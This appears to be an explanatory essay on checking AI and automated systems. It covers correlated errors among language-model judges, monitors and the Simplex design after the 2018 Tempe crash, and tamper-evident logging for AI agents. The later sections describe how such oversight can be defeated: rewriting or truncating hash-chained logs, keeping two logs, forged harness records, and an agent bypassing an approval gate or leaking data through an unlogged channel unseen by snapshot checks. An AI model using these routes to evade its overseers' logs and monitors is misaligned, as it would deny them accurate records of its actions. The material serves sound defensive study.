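Comparing several answers from one model, as SelfCheckGPT does, can reveal errors when the model is unsure. If the model has a 30% chance of giving a certain wrong answer each time, all five of five samples will contain that answer only about 0.2% of the time. But if it has misunderstood the question and gives the wrong answer 98% of the time, all five will contain the same error about 90% of the time.

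Running the model with more randomness doesn't reliably solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a model's code varied less than the code it had learned from, and changing the prompt or the randomness setting didn't fix the problem. The usual remedy is to ask a different model, on the assumption that it will make different mistakes.

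### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers made the same assumption decades before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the majority output counts as correct. Some engineers also proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and accepting any output on which both versions agreed.

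The classic test of the independence assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

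Six of the programs never failed, and the other 21 were right more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Shared teaching doesn't explain the pattern, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

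Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one program and did not claim that N-version programming was useless. Some supporters of the technique still attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Five agent systems produced 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometry mistake. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

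Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 failed about 173 times on average, and a group of three failed only about a quarter less often than that.

### What shared causes do to the arithmetic

Suppose three checkers examine a chatbot's answers, and each misses 10% of the wrong ones. If they miss errors independently, the chance that all three miss a given wrong answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000.

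Now suppose that half of each checker's misses share a cause, such as an ambiguous sentence in the refund policy that all three misread. That cause alone makes all three miss 5% of the errors. Their separate misses add only about 0.01%, so roughly 50 of every 1,000 wrong answers get through. Each checker is as accurate as before, but the panel now lets through 50 times as many errors. Adding more checkers with the same weakness would not bring the figure below 5%.

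### How often language models err alike

Kim and colleagues measured this overlap on two sets of multiple-choice results. The first covered 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. The second covered 349 models, and most of its questions had ten options. The corresponding figures were 42% and 13%.

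Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the figures, since two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as sharing an error. But the overlap was larger for models from the same company, and it grew with accuracy even among models from different companies. One pair with different developers and no publicly stated connection chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so a buyer who picks models from two companies may get two that are nearly the same.

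Newer studies look at panels of judges, in which several models vote on whether an answer is right or which of two is better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To express the overlap as a number of independent votes, Kohli used a standard formula from survey statistics:

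effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. However many judges with that correlation join the panel, it can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those. The correct answer to each item was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the errors may be defensible readings.

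*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three much stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs of responses. Each judge picked the better response 91% to 93% of the time. Yet their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, the three judges were worth 1.4 independent votes. The correlation estimate is rough because the judges made few errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 0.68.

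Adding weaker models can make a panel's errors somewhat more independent. The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. In their introduction, Hossain and colleagues write that mixing the two groups gave the most accurate majority votes, but this held on only one of two datasets. On the 400 pairs above, the mixed panel of eleven was right less often than the three strong judges (91.5% versus 93.3%) because the small models were much less accurate. As the researchers note, the number of effective votes describes how much independent information a panel holds but doesn't predict how often its majority will be right.

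### Checking the messages between agents

When several agents divide a task, an error can also arise in the messages between them. Suppose the airline uses one agent to look up bookings and another to calculate refunds. The first finds that the customer bought the ticket three days ago and sends the number 3. The second reads the 3 as hours, applies the 24-hour rule, and refunds the full €420. Its calculation is correct given the message it received, and another refund agent reading the same message would agree with it.

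*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an auditing system for such cases. The system represents a run as a graph, with agents as points and messages as links, so auditors can assess each agent's output and each message separately. In the refund example, the agents' outputs would look sound, but the message would fail because it left out the unit. Huang and colleagues argue that auditors who see only a transcript tend to blame the last agent that handled the answer. The auditors in TRUST are ordinary programs, language models and human experts. They stake money on their verdicts, and their votes count in proportion to their stakes.

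In the researchers' tests, the graph method found the root cause of a failure 70% of the time, compared with 54% to 63% for standard methods. They also report 72.4% accuracy for the framework across several models and benchmarks, and an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.89 in human studies. The root-cause result supports using the scores to investigate a known failure, but it doesn't show how often a run with good scores is wrong, which an operator would need to know before relying on the scores during the run.

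Huang and colleagues claim that the voting gives correct verdicts even if 30% of the participants are hostile. Even within that limit, the vote can be wrong if honest auditors run similar models and make the same mistake.

### When two models agree

The table compares two cases for a pair of hypothetical models that each get 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong. In the first, the models' errors are independent. In the second, half of each model's errors are on questions the other also gets wrong.

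| | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Models disagree | 180 | 100 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 5.6% |

The models with shared errors agree more often, on 90% of the questions instead of 82%, but their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. An answer they agree on is still more reliable than a single model's, which would be wrong 10% of the time. Counting agreements is not enough to tell which column applies, because two more accurate models with independent errors could also agree 90% of the time.

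Disagreement is informative in both columns because when two answers conflict, at least one must be wrong, however similar the models' training. The same is true of two car sensors that report different objects in the same place. For open-ended answers, someone first has to establish that they differ in more than wording.

Disagreement between models doesn't show which answer is wrong, and a majority vote may pick a wrong one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model scored 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A user can pick the best model only after testing all of them on questions with known answers. An airline whose models disagree about a refund can settle the matter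 more easily by looking up the purchase date in the booking database.

Even when two models agree on the right answer, one may have reached it by luck. Huang and colleagues give the example of a 58-year-old heart patient whose stroke risk two models correctly score at 2 points. One model follows the scoring rules, while the other ignores the doctor's note that the patient has high blood pressure and infers it from a kidney test instead. The second model would get the score wrong for a patient with high blood pressure and a normal kidney test.

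Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers. The airline's staff could work out 200 refunds by hand and count the refunds that both models got wrong. They would expect about 2 such cases under the table's first column and 10 under its second.

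## Checking whether the parts of a vehicle agree: the 2018 Tempe crash

A self-driving car has only seconds to deal with a disagreement between its parts. On the evening of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving test car run by Uber struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing its classification of her and never predicted that she would cross.

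The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), eight radars and eleven cameras. Uber relied on an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber and published a timeline of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

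### How the software lost track of the pedestrian

The perception stage of the software combined the sensor signals into objects and classified each as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The prediction stage then used each object's class and earlier positions to estimate where it would go. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along it, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. Whenever perception changed an object's class, prediction discarded the object's earlier positions.

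The car was in the right-hand lane, and the woman was crossing from its left.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other (lidar) | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
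| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (lidar) | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | Fully in the car's path |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every prediction placed the pedestrian outside the car's path. The software then planned to steer around her to the right, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

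Uber's software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only from a person's observed movement, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

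### A one-second delay before braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³, to prevent a collision. In an emergency, the software delayed its response for one second while it rechecked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

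After the delay, the software would brake as hard as Uber allowed, but only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The alert in Tempe came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had spent about five of the last six seconds looking down. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

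Removing the delay alone would probably have made little difference. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. Braking could increase at no more than 5 m/s³, so it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach the 7 m/s² limit, and the car would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised the 5 m/s³ limit to 20. Those changes would have cut the impact speed to roughly 23 mph, but to avoid the collision the software needed to recognise the danger earlier.

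The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react.

### The carmaker's own emergency braking

Volvo had equipped the car with City Safety, a system that warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo's radar and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other. The car's brake module also had no rule for which command to prioritize if both systems sent one.

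Volvo later simulated the crash with City Safety switched on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of the 20 simulations because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

The simulation may be too favourable. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. To fall below 10 mph, the car would have had to slow by more than 33 mph, but the NTSB gives City Safety's maximum speed reduction as 28 mph for pedestrians and 30 mph for cyclists. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, provided better evidence by recreating the crash on a closed track with the same model of car and a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed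 significantly before hitting it. City Safety would therefore probably have prevented the collision or made it less severe.

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber also ran a simulation in which it fed the sensor data from the crash into its September 2018 software, which no longer discarded an object's earlier positions when its class changed. Uber reported that this version recognised the pedestrian from about 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber had been revising the software since the crash, so the software's success in this one case is weak evidence of how it would handle others.

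### Contradictions in the recorded data

Uber's software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so a check on whether each part was running would have passed. Comparing the parts with one another, or comparing one part's outputs over time, could have revealed the problem.

By 4.2 seconds before impact, Uber's software had classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, then as "other", then as a vehicle again. Real objects don't change like this, so a rule against such reversals would have raised an alarm with the car about 80 metres away. An engineer might reasonably ignore the first change, because it came when the lidar took over from the radar. Even so, the lidar's own classifications began switching back and forth 3.8 seconds before impact, which still left time to stop. The check would have needed to track the pedestrian separately, perhaps by position, because Uber's software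 treated her as a new object after each change.

The predictions also conflicted with her actual movements. The software kept predicting that she would stay still or move along the left lane, but in the last 3.9 seconds she crossed that entire lane, which was 4.1 metres wide, and entered the car's lane. A program that stored each prediction and compared it with her later positions could have detected the error.

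It is less clear that a check on agreement between sensors would have helped. The radar detected the pedestrian 0.4 seconds before the lidar did, but she was then about 107 metres away and may have been beyond the lidar's range, which was only "over 100 meters". The timeline attributes every classification to radar or lidar, and on the forward camera's recording she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. A rule that the camera must confirm every lidar object might have raised an alarm three seconds before she became visible. On a dark road, however, the same rule might raise an alarm for every object beyond the headlights.

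It is easy to pick the right rules after a crash. The NTSB did not test how often rules like these would have fired on ordinary trips. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, so a rule that raised a false alarm on one trip in a hundred would have raised about 500 on this route alone.

### Model assertions

Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, showed how to turn such expectations into code, and mentioned the Tempe crash as an example of the errors they wanted to catch. A model assertion is a function that reads a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious an apparent error is. Zero means that it has nothing to report. A simple assertion for the changing classes in Tempe might be:

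```python
def class_changes(classes):
    changes = 0
    for earlier, later in zip(classes, classes[1:]):
        if earlier != later:
            changes += 1
    return changes
```

For an object classified as vehicle, other and vehicle, this returns 2. An engineer then decides what score should trigger a response.

The researchers' example for self-driving cars compares the boxes that two models draw around objects, one using lidar and the other using camera images. It counts the lidar boxes that overlap no camera box. If the count isn't zero, at least one model has made a mistake. The printed example does not count camera boxes that overlap no lidar box, so it would not flag an object that only the camera model had found. No version of the check can detect an object that both models miss, which may well happen if, for example, the object is hidden behind a truck.

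Kang and colleagues randomly chose 50 alarms from each of six assertions and checked by hand whether the model had made an error. Precision, here the share of alarms (not approvals) that were right, was 98% for agreement between lidar and camera, 96% for objects that flicker in and out of a video, and 88% for objects that appear only briefly. It was 100% for the other three, including one that looked for vehicles overlapping in impossible ways. None of the assertions took more than 60 lines of code.

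The model had high confidence in some of the errors, so a monitor that looked only for low confidence would have missed them. But the precision figures don't measure how many errors the assertions missed. On the driving data, the camera model initially scored only 10.6 out of 100 on a standard measure of object detection, so most alarms were likely to be right. The same assertion might have much lower precision on a better model. The driving test also covered only vehicles, not pedestrians.

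An assertion can correctly flag an error that poses no danger. If the camera model misses a parked car on the far side of the road, the sensors disagree, but the driving software doesn't need to brake.

### Monitors that follow several parts at once

More recent monitors are designed to predict collisions rather than find individual errors. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) argue in *EvoEye* that errors that spread between parts can cause a crash even when no single part looks abnormal. At each moment, their monitor reads messages from a driving system's perception, prediction, planning and control stages: the detected objects, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and the commands to the steering and brakes. It uses a recent sequence of these messages to estimate the risk of a collision within the next few seconds.

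The researchers trained the monitor on simulated drives in which they knew whether a collision followed. They tested it with Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in highway and urban scenarios. They set the alarm threshold so that the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of the moments that did not precede a collision. At that threshold, the share of pre-collision moments it flagged was 37.8 percentage points higher than the best competing method's in one set of scenarios and 29.8 points higher in the other. The median warning came 4.2 seconds before the collision in the first set and 2.8 seconds before it in the second. Each calculation took about 2.5 milliseconds.

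Those warning times would be useful, since the Tempe car could have stopped in less than three seconds. But an improvement over another method doesn't show what share of collisions the monitor still misses, and a 5% false-alarm rate is high for a car. If the rate were the same in ordinary driving, the alarm would be on for about three minutes in every hour of safe travel. A car could slow slightly or increase its distance from other vehicles at each alarm, but it couldn't brake hard every time.

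Cheng and colleagues also used the monitor's mistakes to choose new scenarios for its training. On dangerous situations that the monitor had previously missed, this improved its F1 score by up to 13.2 points more than choosing scenarios at random or searching only for crashes. The method relies on simulation, as Uber's test of its revised software did, so the monitor can learn only from hazards that the simulator can produce.

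Failures can start in any stage. *MoDitector* (2025) describes a pre-release testing tool that searches for failures caused by a single part of a driving system. It found about 75 in prediction, 72 in planning, 55 in perception and 14 in control. These counts partly reflect how the tool searches, so they don't indicate how often each part fails on the road, but they suggest that checking perception alone would miss many failures.

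Other monitors check the internal workings of a single part. The one in *TRIM* (2026) tracks the internal signals of a neural network that finds objects in lidar data, looking for signs that the network has missed something. Because it follows these signals over time, it can use more than the current lidar frame, and it separated failures from normal operation better than a matched monitor that used one frame at a time. A record over time would also have been useful in Tempe, where the sequence of classifications was obviously absurd even though no single classification was.

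### What must follow an alarm

In Tempe, the software raised its own alarm only 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car travelled about 19 metres during the delay that followed. A better monitor would have made little difference if it had raised its alarm no earlier and the software had responded in the same way.

In a separate experiment, detecting faults was not enough to help a car complete more missions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested monitors on simulated missions with random faults, such as a planner that skips a checkpoint the car must visit. A monitor that examined only the car's current state detected 41% of the faults and triggered about 30 fallbacks on average, but the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as without a monitor. A monitor that checked only for unsafe driving detected none of the faults, because a car can skip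 a checkpoint while driving safely. The paper's own method predicts where each command will lead and rejects commands that would make the mission impossible to complete, which raised the success rate.

When sensors disagree, the system may also have to decide which one to trust. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests, as an optional extension, using a model to predict the current scene from earlier scenes and the car's own movement. If the camera's data differ from the prediction much more than the radar's do, the camera is more likely to be wrong. In Tempe, this method would have required the software to keep the history that it was discarding.

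A car could instead slow down whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, without working out which is right. It would then brake more often for obstacles that don't exist, which is also dangerous. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, other vehicles rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times. The NTSB doesn't attribute those crashes to sudden braking, but frequent braking for no visible reason would probably cause more of them.

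### The Simplex design and stopping distance

Simplex is a standard engineering design for acting on an alarm. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe a version for systems that include machine learning. A complex controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify, does the driving, and a much simpler controller that engineers have verified can take over. A monitor switches to the simple controller when the complex one is about to do something unsafe. Engineers call this general approach runtime assurance.

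The complex controller can make any mistake it likes as long as the switch happens while the simple controller can still keep the car safe. Suppose that the simple controller can only brake in a straight line. Let *d* be the distance to an obstacle, *v* the car's speed, *t* the delay before the brakes take effect and *a* the deceleration once they do. During the delay the car travels *vt*, and braking takes another *v*²/(2*a*). The simple controller can stop in time only if

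*d* ≥ *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

For a car travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) with a half-second delay and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the required distance is

20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 ≈ 43 metres.

The complex controller can continue to drive at 60 metres, but switching at 40 metres is too late to guarantee a stop. If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch at about 45 metres. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at 25 mph, the maximum that Uber set when it resumed testing, the car would need only about 16 metres.

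The Tempe car was travelling at almost exactly 20 m/s. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 243 feet (74 metres) away. A simple braking controller would have needed 43 metres to stop the car, so it would have had about 31 metres to spare. The car passed the 43-metre mark a little more than two seconds before impact.

But the result also depends on which objects the monitor counts as obstacles. At the 43-metre mark, Uber's software had classified the pedestrian as a bicycle that would continue along the left lane. A monitor that relied on this prediction would not have switched. One that ignored predictions and counted only objects already in the car's lane would have switched about 1.5 seconds before impact, with 28 metres left. With the same delay and deceleration, the car would have hit her at about 29 mph instead of 39.

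To stop the car in time, the monitor would have had to allow for an object in the next lane moving into the car's path. If it did this for every object, the car would brake for every cyclist and car beside it. One possible compromise is to do this only when an object's class keeps changing. A class-change assertion would then make the monitor stop relying on the predicted path, rather than brake the car directly. Nobody has shown that this would keep false alarms low enough, but it would use the warning in the Tempe data while the car could still stop.

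*Perception Simplex* (2022) applies the design to missed obstacles. A separate safety layer detects obstacles with a simpler method whose limits engineers can verify. If the main system misses an obstacle that the car might hit, the safety layer takes control and abandons the trip. Its guarantee covers only failures to detect that an object exists. Uber's software detected an object in Tempe but predicted its path wrongly, so this guarantee alone would not have covered the crash.

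### What the guarantee assumes

The stopping-distance condition guarantees nothing if the sensors report the wrong distance or lose the obstacle. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examined what happens when perception errors make objects disappear. In its highway tests, the vehicle ahead vanished from the car's data for more than 0.4 seconds. When it returned, the controller treated it as newly detected, much as Uber's software treated the pedestrian after each change of class. Braking started an average of 0.6 seconds late, and the car crashed in 27.3% of the runs. At 20 m/s, the car travels 12 of the 43 metres during that delay.

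The physical model must also be right. The figure of 6 m/s² is an assumption about the brakes, the tyres and the road. Police tests at the Tempe site found that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on the dry surface. On a slippery road it might brake at only 3 m/s².

| Assumed deceleration | Distance needed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 9 m/s² | 32 m |
| 6 m/s² | 43 m |
| 3 m/s² | 77 m |

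A monitor set for 6 m/s² would switch much too late on the slippery road. One set for 3 m/s² would be safe in both conditions, but on a dry road it would often brake when the complex controller still had plenty of room.

Finally, the fallback must be safe. A car can almost always brake, whereas the service agents in the airline and retail tests often failed to find any acceptable action after a checker blocked them. But stopping suddenly in a fast lane may cause a collision from behind, and stopping on a railway crossing is more dangerous than continuing to move. A full design may need a fallback that can steer to the roadside, which is harder to verify than one that only brakes.

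Uber relied on a human operator as the fallback for its automated system. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automated systems and get worse as failures become rarer. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and its supervisors rarely reviewed the videos that would have revealed the distraction.

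When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber had moved its radars to a different frequency, and the two companies had worked out which system's braking command the car should follow when both sent one.

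## Checking the log itself: tamper evidence, comparison with real changes, and replay

The NTSB reconstructed the Tempe crash from data that Uber supplied. People who investigate an AI agent usually also rely on its operator, who wrote and stored the log. They need to know whether that log is intact, complete and accurate.

Suppose the imaginary airline's agent paid two refunds on Monday, one of €340 and one of €420. The log is intact if nobody has changed it since the software wrote it, complete if it has an entry for every refund, and true if each entry matches what happened. If the software recorded only the €340 refund and nobody changed the log afterwards, the log is intact and true but incomplete. If it recorded both refunds but entered €240 instead of €340, the log is intact and complete but not true. If a clerk later corrected that figure, the log is complete and true but no longer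 intact.

An auditor can look for alterations, compare the log with changes in the outside world, and check whether the recorded run obeyed the rules.

### How a hash chain reveals an edit

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a standard one, returns 256 bits. Changing a single character of the data gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

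*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ).

The symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. The table shows a log with three records. Someone has edited the second to hide an overpayment. (The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.)

| Entry | Original record | Stored hash | Record after the edit | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up booking QX4T7L | 5c1e | Looked up booking QX4T7L | 5c1e |
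| 2 | Refunded €420 | a97b | Refunded €340 | 03d8 |
| 3 | Emailed receipt | e240 | Emailed receipt | 71fc |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 03d8 for the second entry, but the log contains a97b. If whoever altered the log replaces a97b with 03d8, the mismatch moves to the third entry, whose stored hash depends on the old value. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, also numbers the entries. Its verifier reports the first break in the chain and whether the cause is a missing number, a wrong link to the previous entry or a changed record.

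### Rebuilding the chain or cutting off its end

The editor can also replace the third hash with 71fc, which makes all the hashes match. SHA-256 is public and anyone can run it on the altered records, so someone who controls the whole log can rewrite it from any point onwards. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, acknowledges this about its own log. Deleting entries from the end is even easier, because the first two entries form a valid chain without the third. A log that has lost its last entries therefore looks the same as one that was always shorter.

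If the hashes are computed with a secret key, people who can write to the log but don't have the key can't alter entries undetected. An operator who has the key still can, so the auditor needs an outside party to hold a checkpoint, which consists of the latest hash and the number of entries.

Suppose the airline sends its bank a checkpoint every night, and Monday's contains the log's last hash, e240, and its number of entries, 3. The rewritten log ends in 71fc, and the shortened log has only two entries, so neither matches the bank's copy. The airline also adds a digital signature to the checkpoint, which only the holder of its secret key can produce, so it can't easily deny having sent those values.

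The checkpoint doesn't protect entries that the software writes later, so with nightly checkpoints, someone can still rewrite Tuesday's entries on Tuesday afternoon. The checkpoint also has to be stored outside the airline's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log the operator runs within its own systems may reveal tampering, but still requires the auditor to trust the operator.

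A dishonest airline could also keep two logs and send different checkpoints to the bank and the regulator. Each log would match its own checkpoints, so the bank and the regulator would discover the fraud only by comparing the checkpoints they received. *NovaFabric* (2026) adopts an existing defence, in which several independent witnesses must sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it.

### Intact records of things that didn't happen

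A hash chain protects a false entry as well as a true one. The harness, the program that runs a model and calls its tools, usually writes the log too. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the harness of aider, an AI programming tool, and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain verified on all 28 runs because the harness had computed the hashes from the false records.

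Records can also have unintended gaps. SWE-agent, a widely used programming harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, for this reason or one other. The rejected calls never ran, so no file changes went unrecorded, but an investigator trying to learn what the model had attempted would not find those calls in the record.

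Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Some newer designs exclude this problem from their scope. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), for example, describes a system that protects the events it receives, but calls completeness an "explicit non-goal".

### Comparing the log with the data store

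An auditor can test whether a log is complete and true by comparing it with what actually changed. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposed a simple version of this test in May 2026. The auditor takes a snapshot of the data store before the run and another after it. *D* is the collection of changes between the two snapshots. *S* is the collection of irreversible actions that the log records as successfully carried out. Each item in either collection consists of an operation and its target, such as (delete, file A). Order doesn't matter, but repeats count. The log passes this consistency check if

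*D* = *S*.

Suppose a folder contains files A, B and C. A manager approves the deletion of A, and the log has an entry for deleting A successfully. The second snapshot contains A and C but not B. The two collections are

*S* = {(delete, A)} and *D* = {(delete, B)}.

They differ, so the log fails. A hash chain would have passed it, because nobody altered the entry. The mismatch also offers a clue to the cause:

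| Change in the data store | Entry in the log | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| B deleted | None | The agent bypassed the gate |
| None | A deleted | Someone forged the entry, or the deletion failed silently |
| B deleted | A deleted | The agent deleted the wrong file |

The last diagnosis isn't certain, because the same mismatch would appear if the deletion of A had failed silently and an intruder had separately deleted B. If the airline runs the comparison only once a week, staff may not discover the loss of B for days.

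### What the comparison cannot see

Reading a file doesn't change it. If the agent opens a list of passport numbers and sends them to an outsider through an unlogged channel, both *D* and *S* are empty and the log passes the check.

The comparison also misses changes made and reversed between snapshots. Suppose the agent replaces a supplier's bank account number at 10:00, a payment goes to the new account at 10:02, and the agent restores the old number at 10:05. If neither change is in the log, snapshots of the supplier records at 9:00 and 11:00 will be identical and the log will pass. An honest agent can also fail the check. If it edits one file twice and logs both edits, *S* contains two changes, but the snapshots show only one. Reading the database's own journal, which lists every write, would solve both problems if the journal is reliable.

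Each item contains only an operation and a target, so an approved edit to the right file passes the comparison even if the agent writes the wrong text. The comparison also can't identify who made a change, so a colleague who deletes a file during the run may cause a false alarm.

Metere acknowledges the problems with reads, content and other people's changes. A companion paper, *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (Metere, 2026), also assumes that attackers can't reach the log's storage. An attacker who could write to both the system and its log could delete B, add an entry for the deletion, and pass the check.

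In 27,000 simulated runs, the comparison caught all 21,600 planted faults and raised no alarm on the 5,400 clean runs. Each fault was one of the four types that the comparison catches by definition, so the experiment shows that the code implements the definition, but not how often real agents fail in ways the comparison misses. The companion paper reports that OpenClaw, an open-source assistant without this check, caught none of the faults in a similar test, while two hardened versions caught all of them. Metere wrote both papers alone and developed the hardened software.

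### A second record that the agent does not control

Emails leave the company, so snapshots of its own files won't reveal them. An auditor can instead compare the agent's log with another system's records. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, invents a firm which claims that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. Zhao first makes the claim precise enough to check: before the agent sent each email with an attachment outside the firm in March, a person had approved the recipient and the file. The agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server stores the approvals, and a mail gateway records each delivery.

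At one point in the example, the agent's log contains three emails, and its hash chain and signatures verify. The gateway's log contains four emails from the agent's account, and the server has no approval for the fourth. The agent may have sent it without logging it, or the log may have dropped the entry. But a person could also have sent it from the same account, so Zhao classifies the fourth email as undecidable rather than a violation.

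Another email does disprove the firm's claim. It appears in both the agent's log and the gateway's, but the server's log, which is complete for that period, contains no approval for it. The agent's chat window recorded a user's click to confirm the email, but the click shows only that someone using that account pressed a button.

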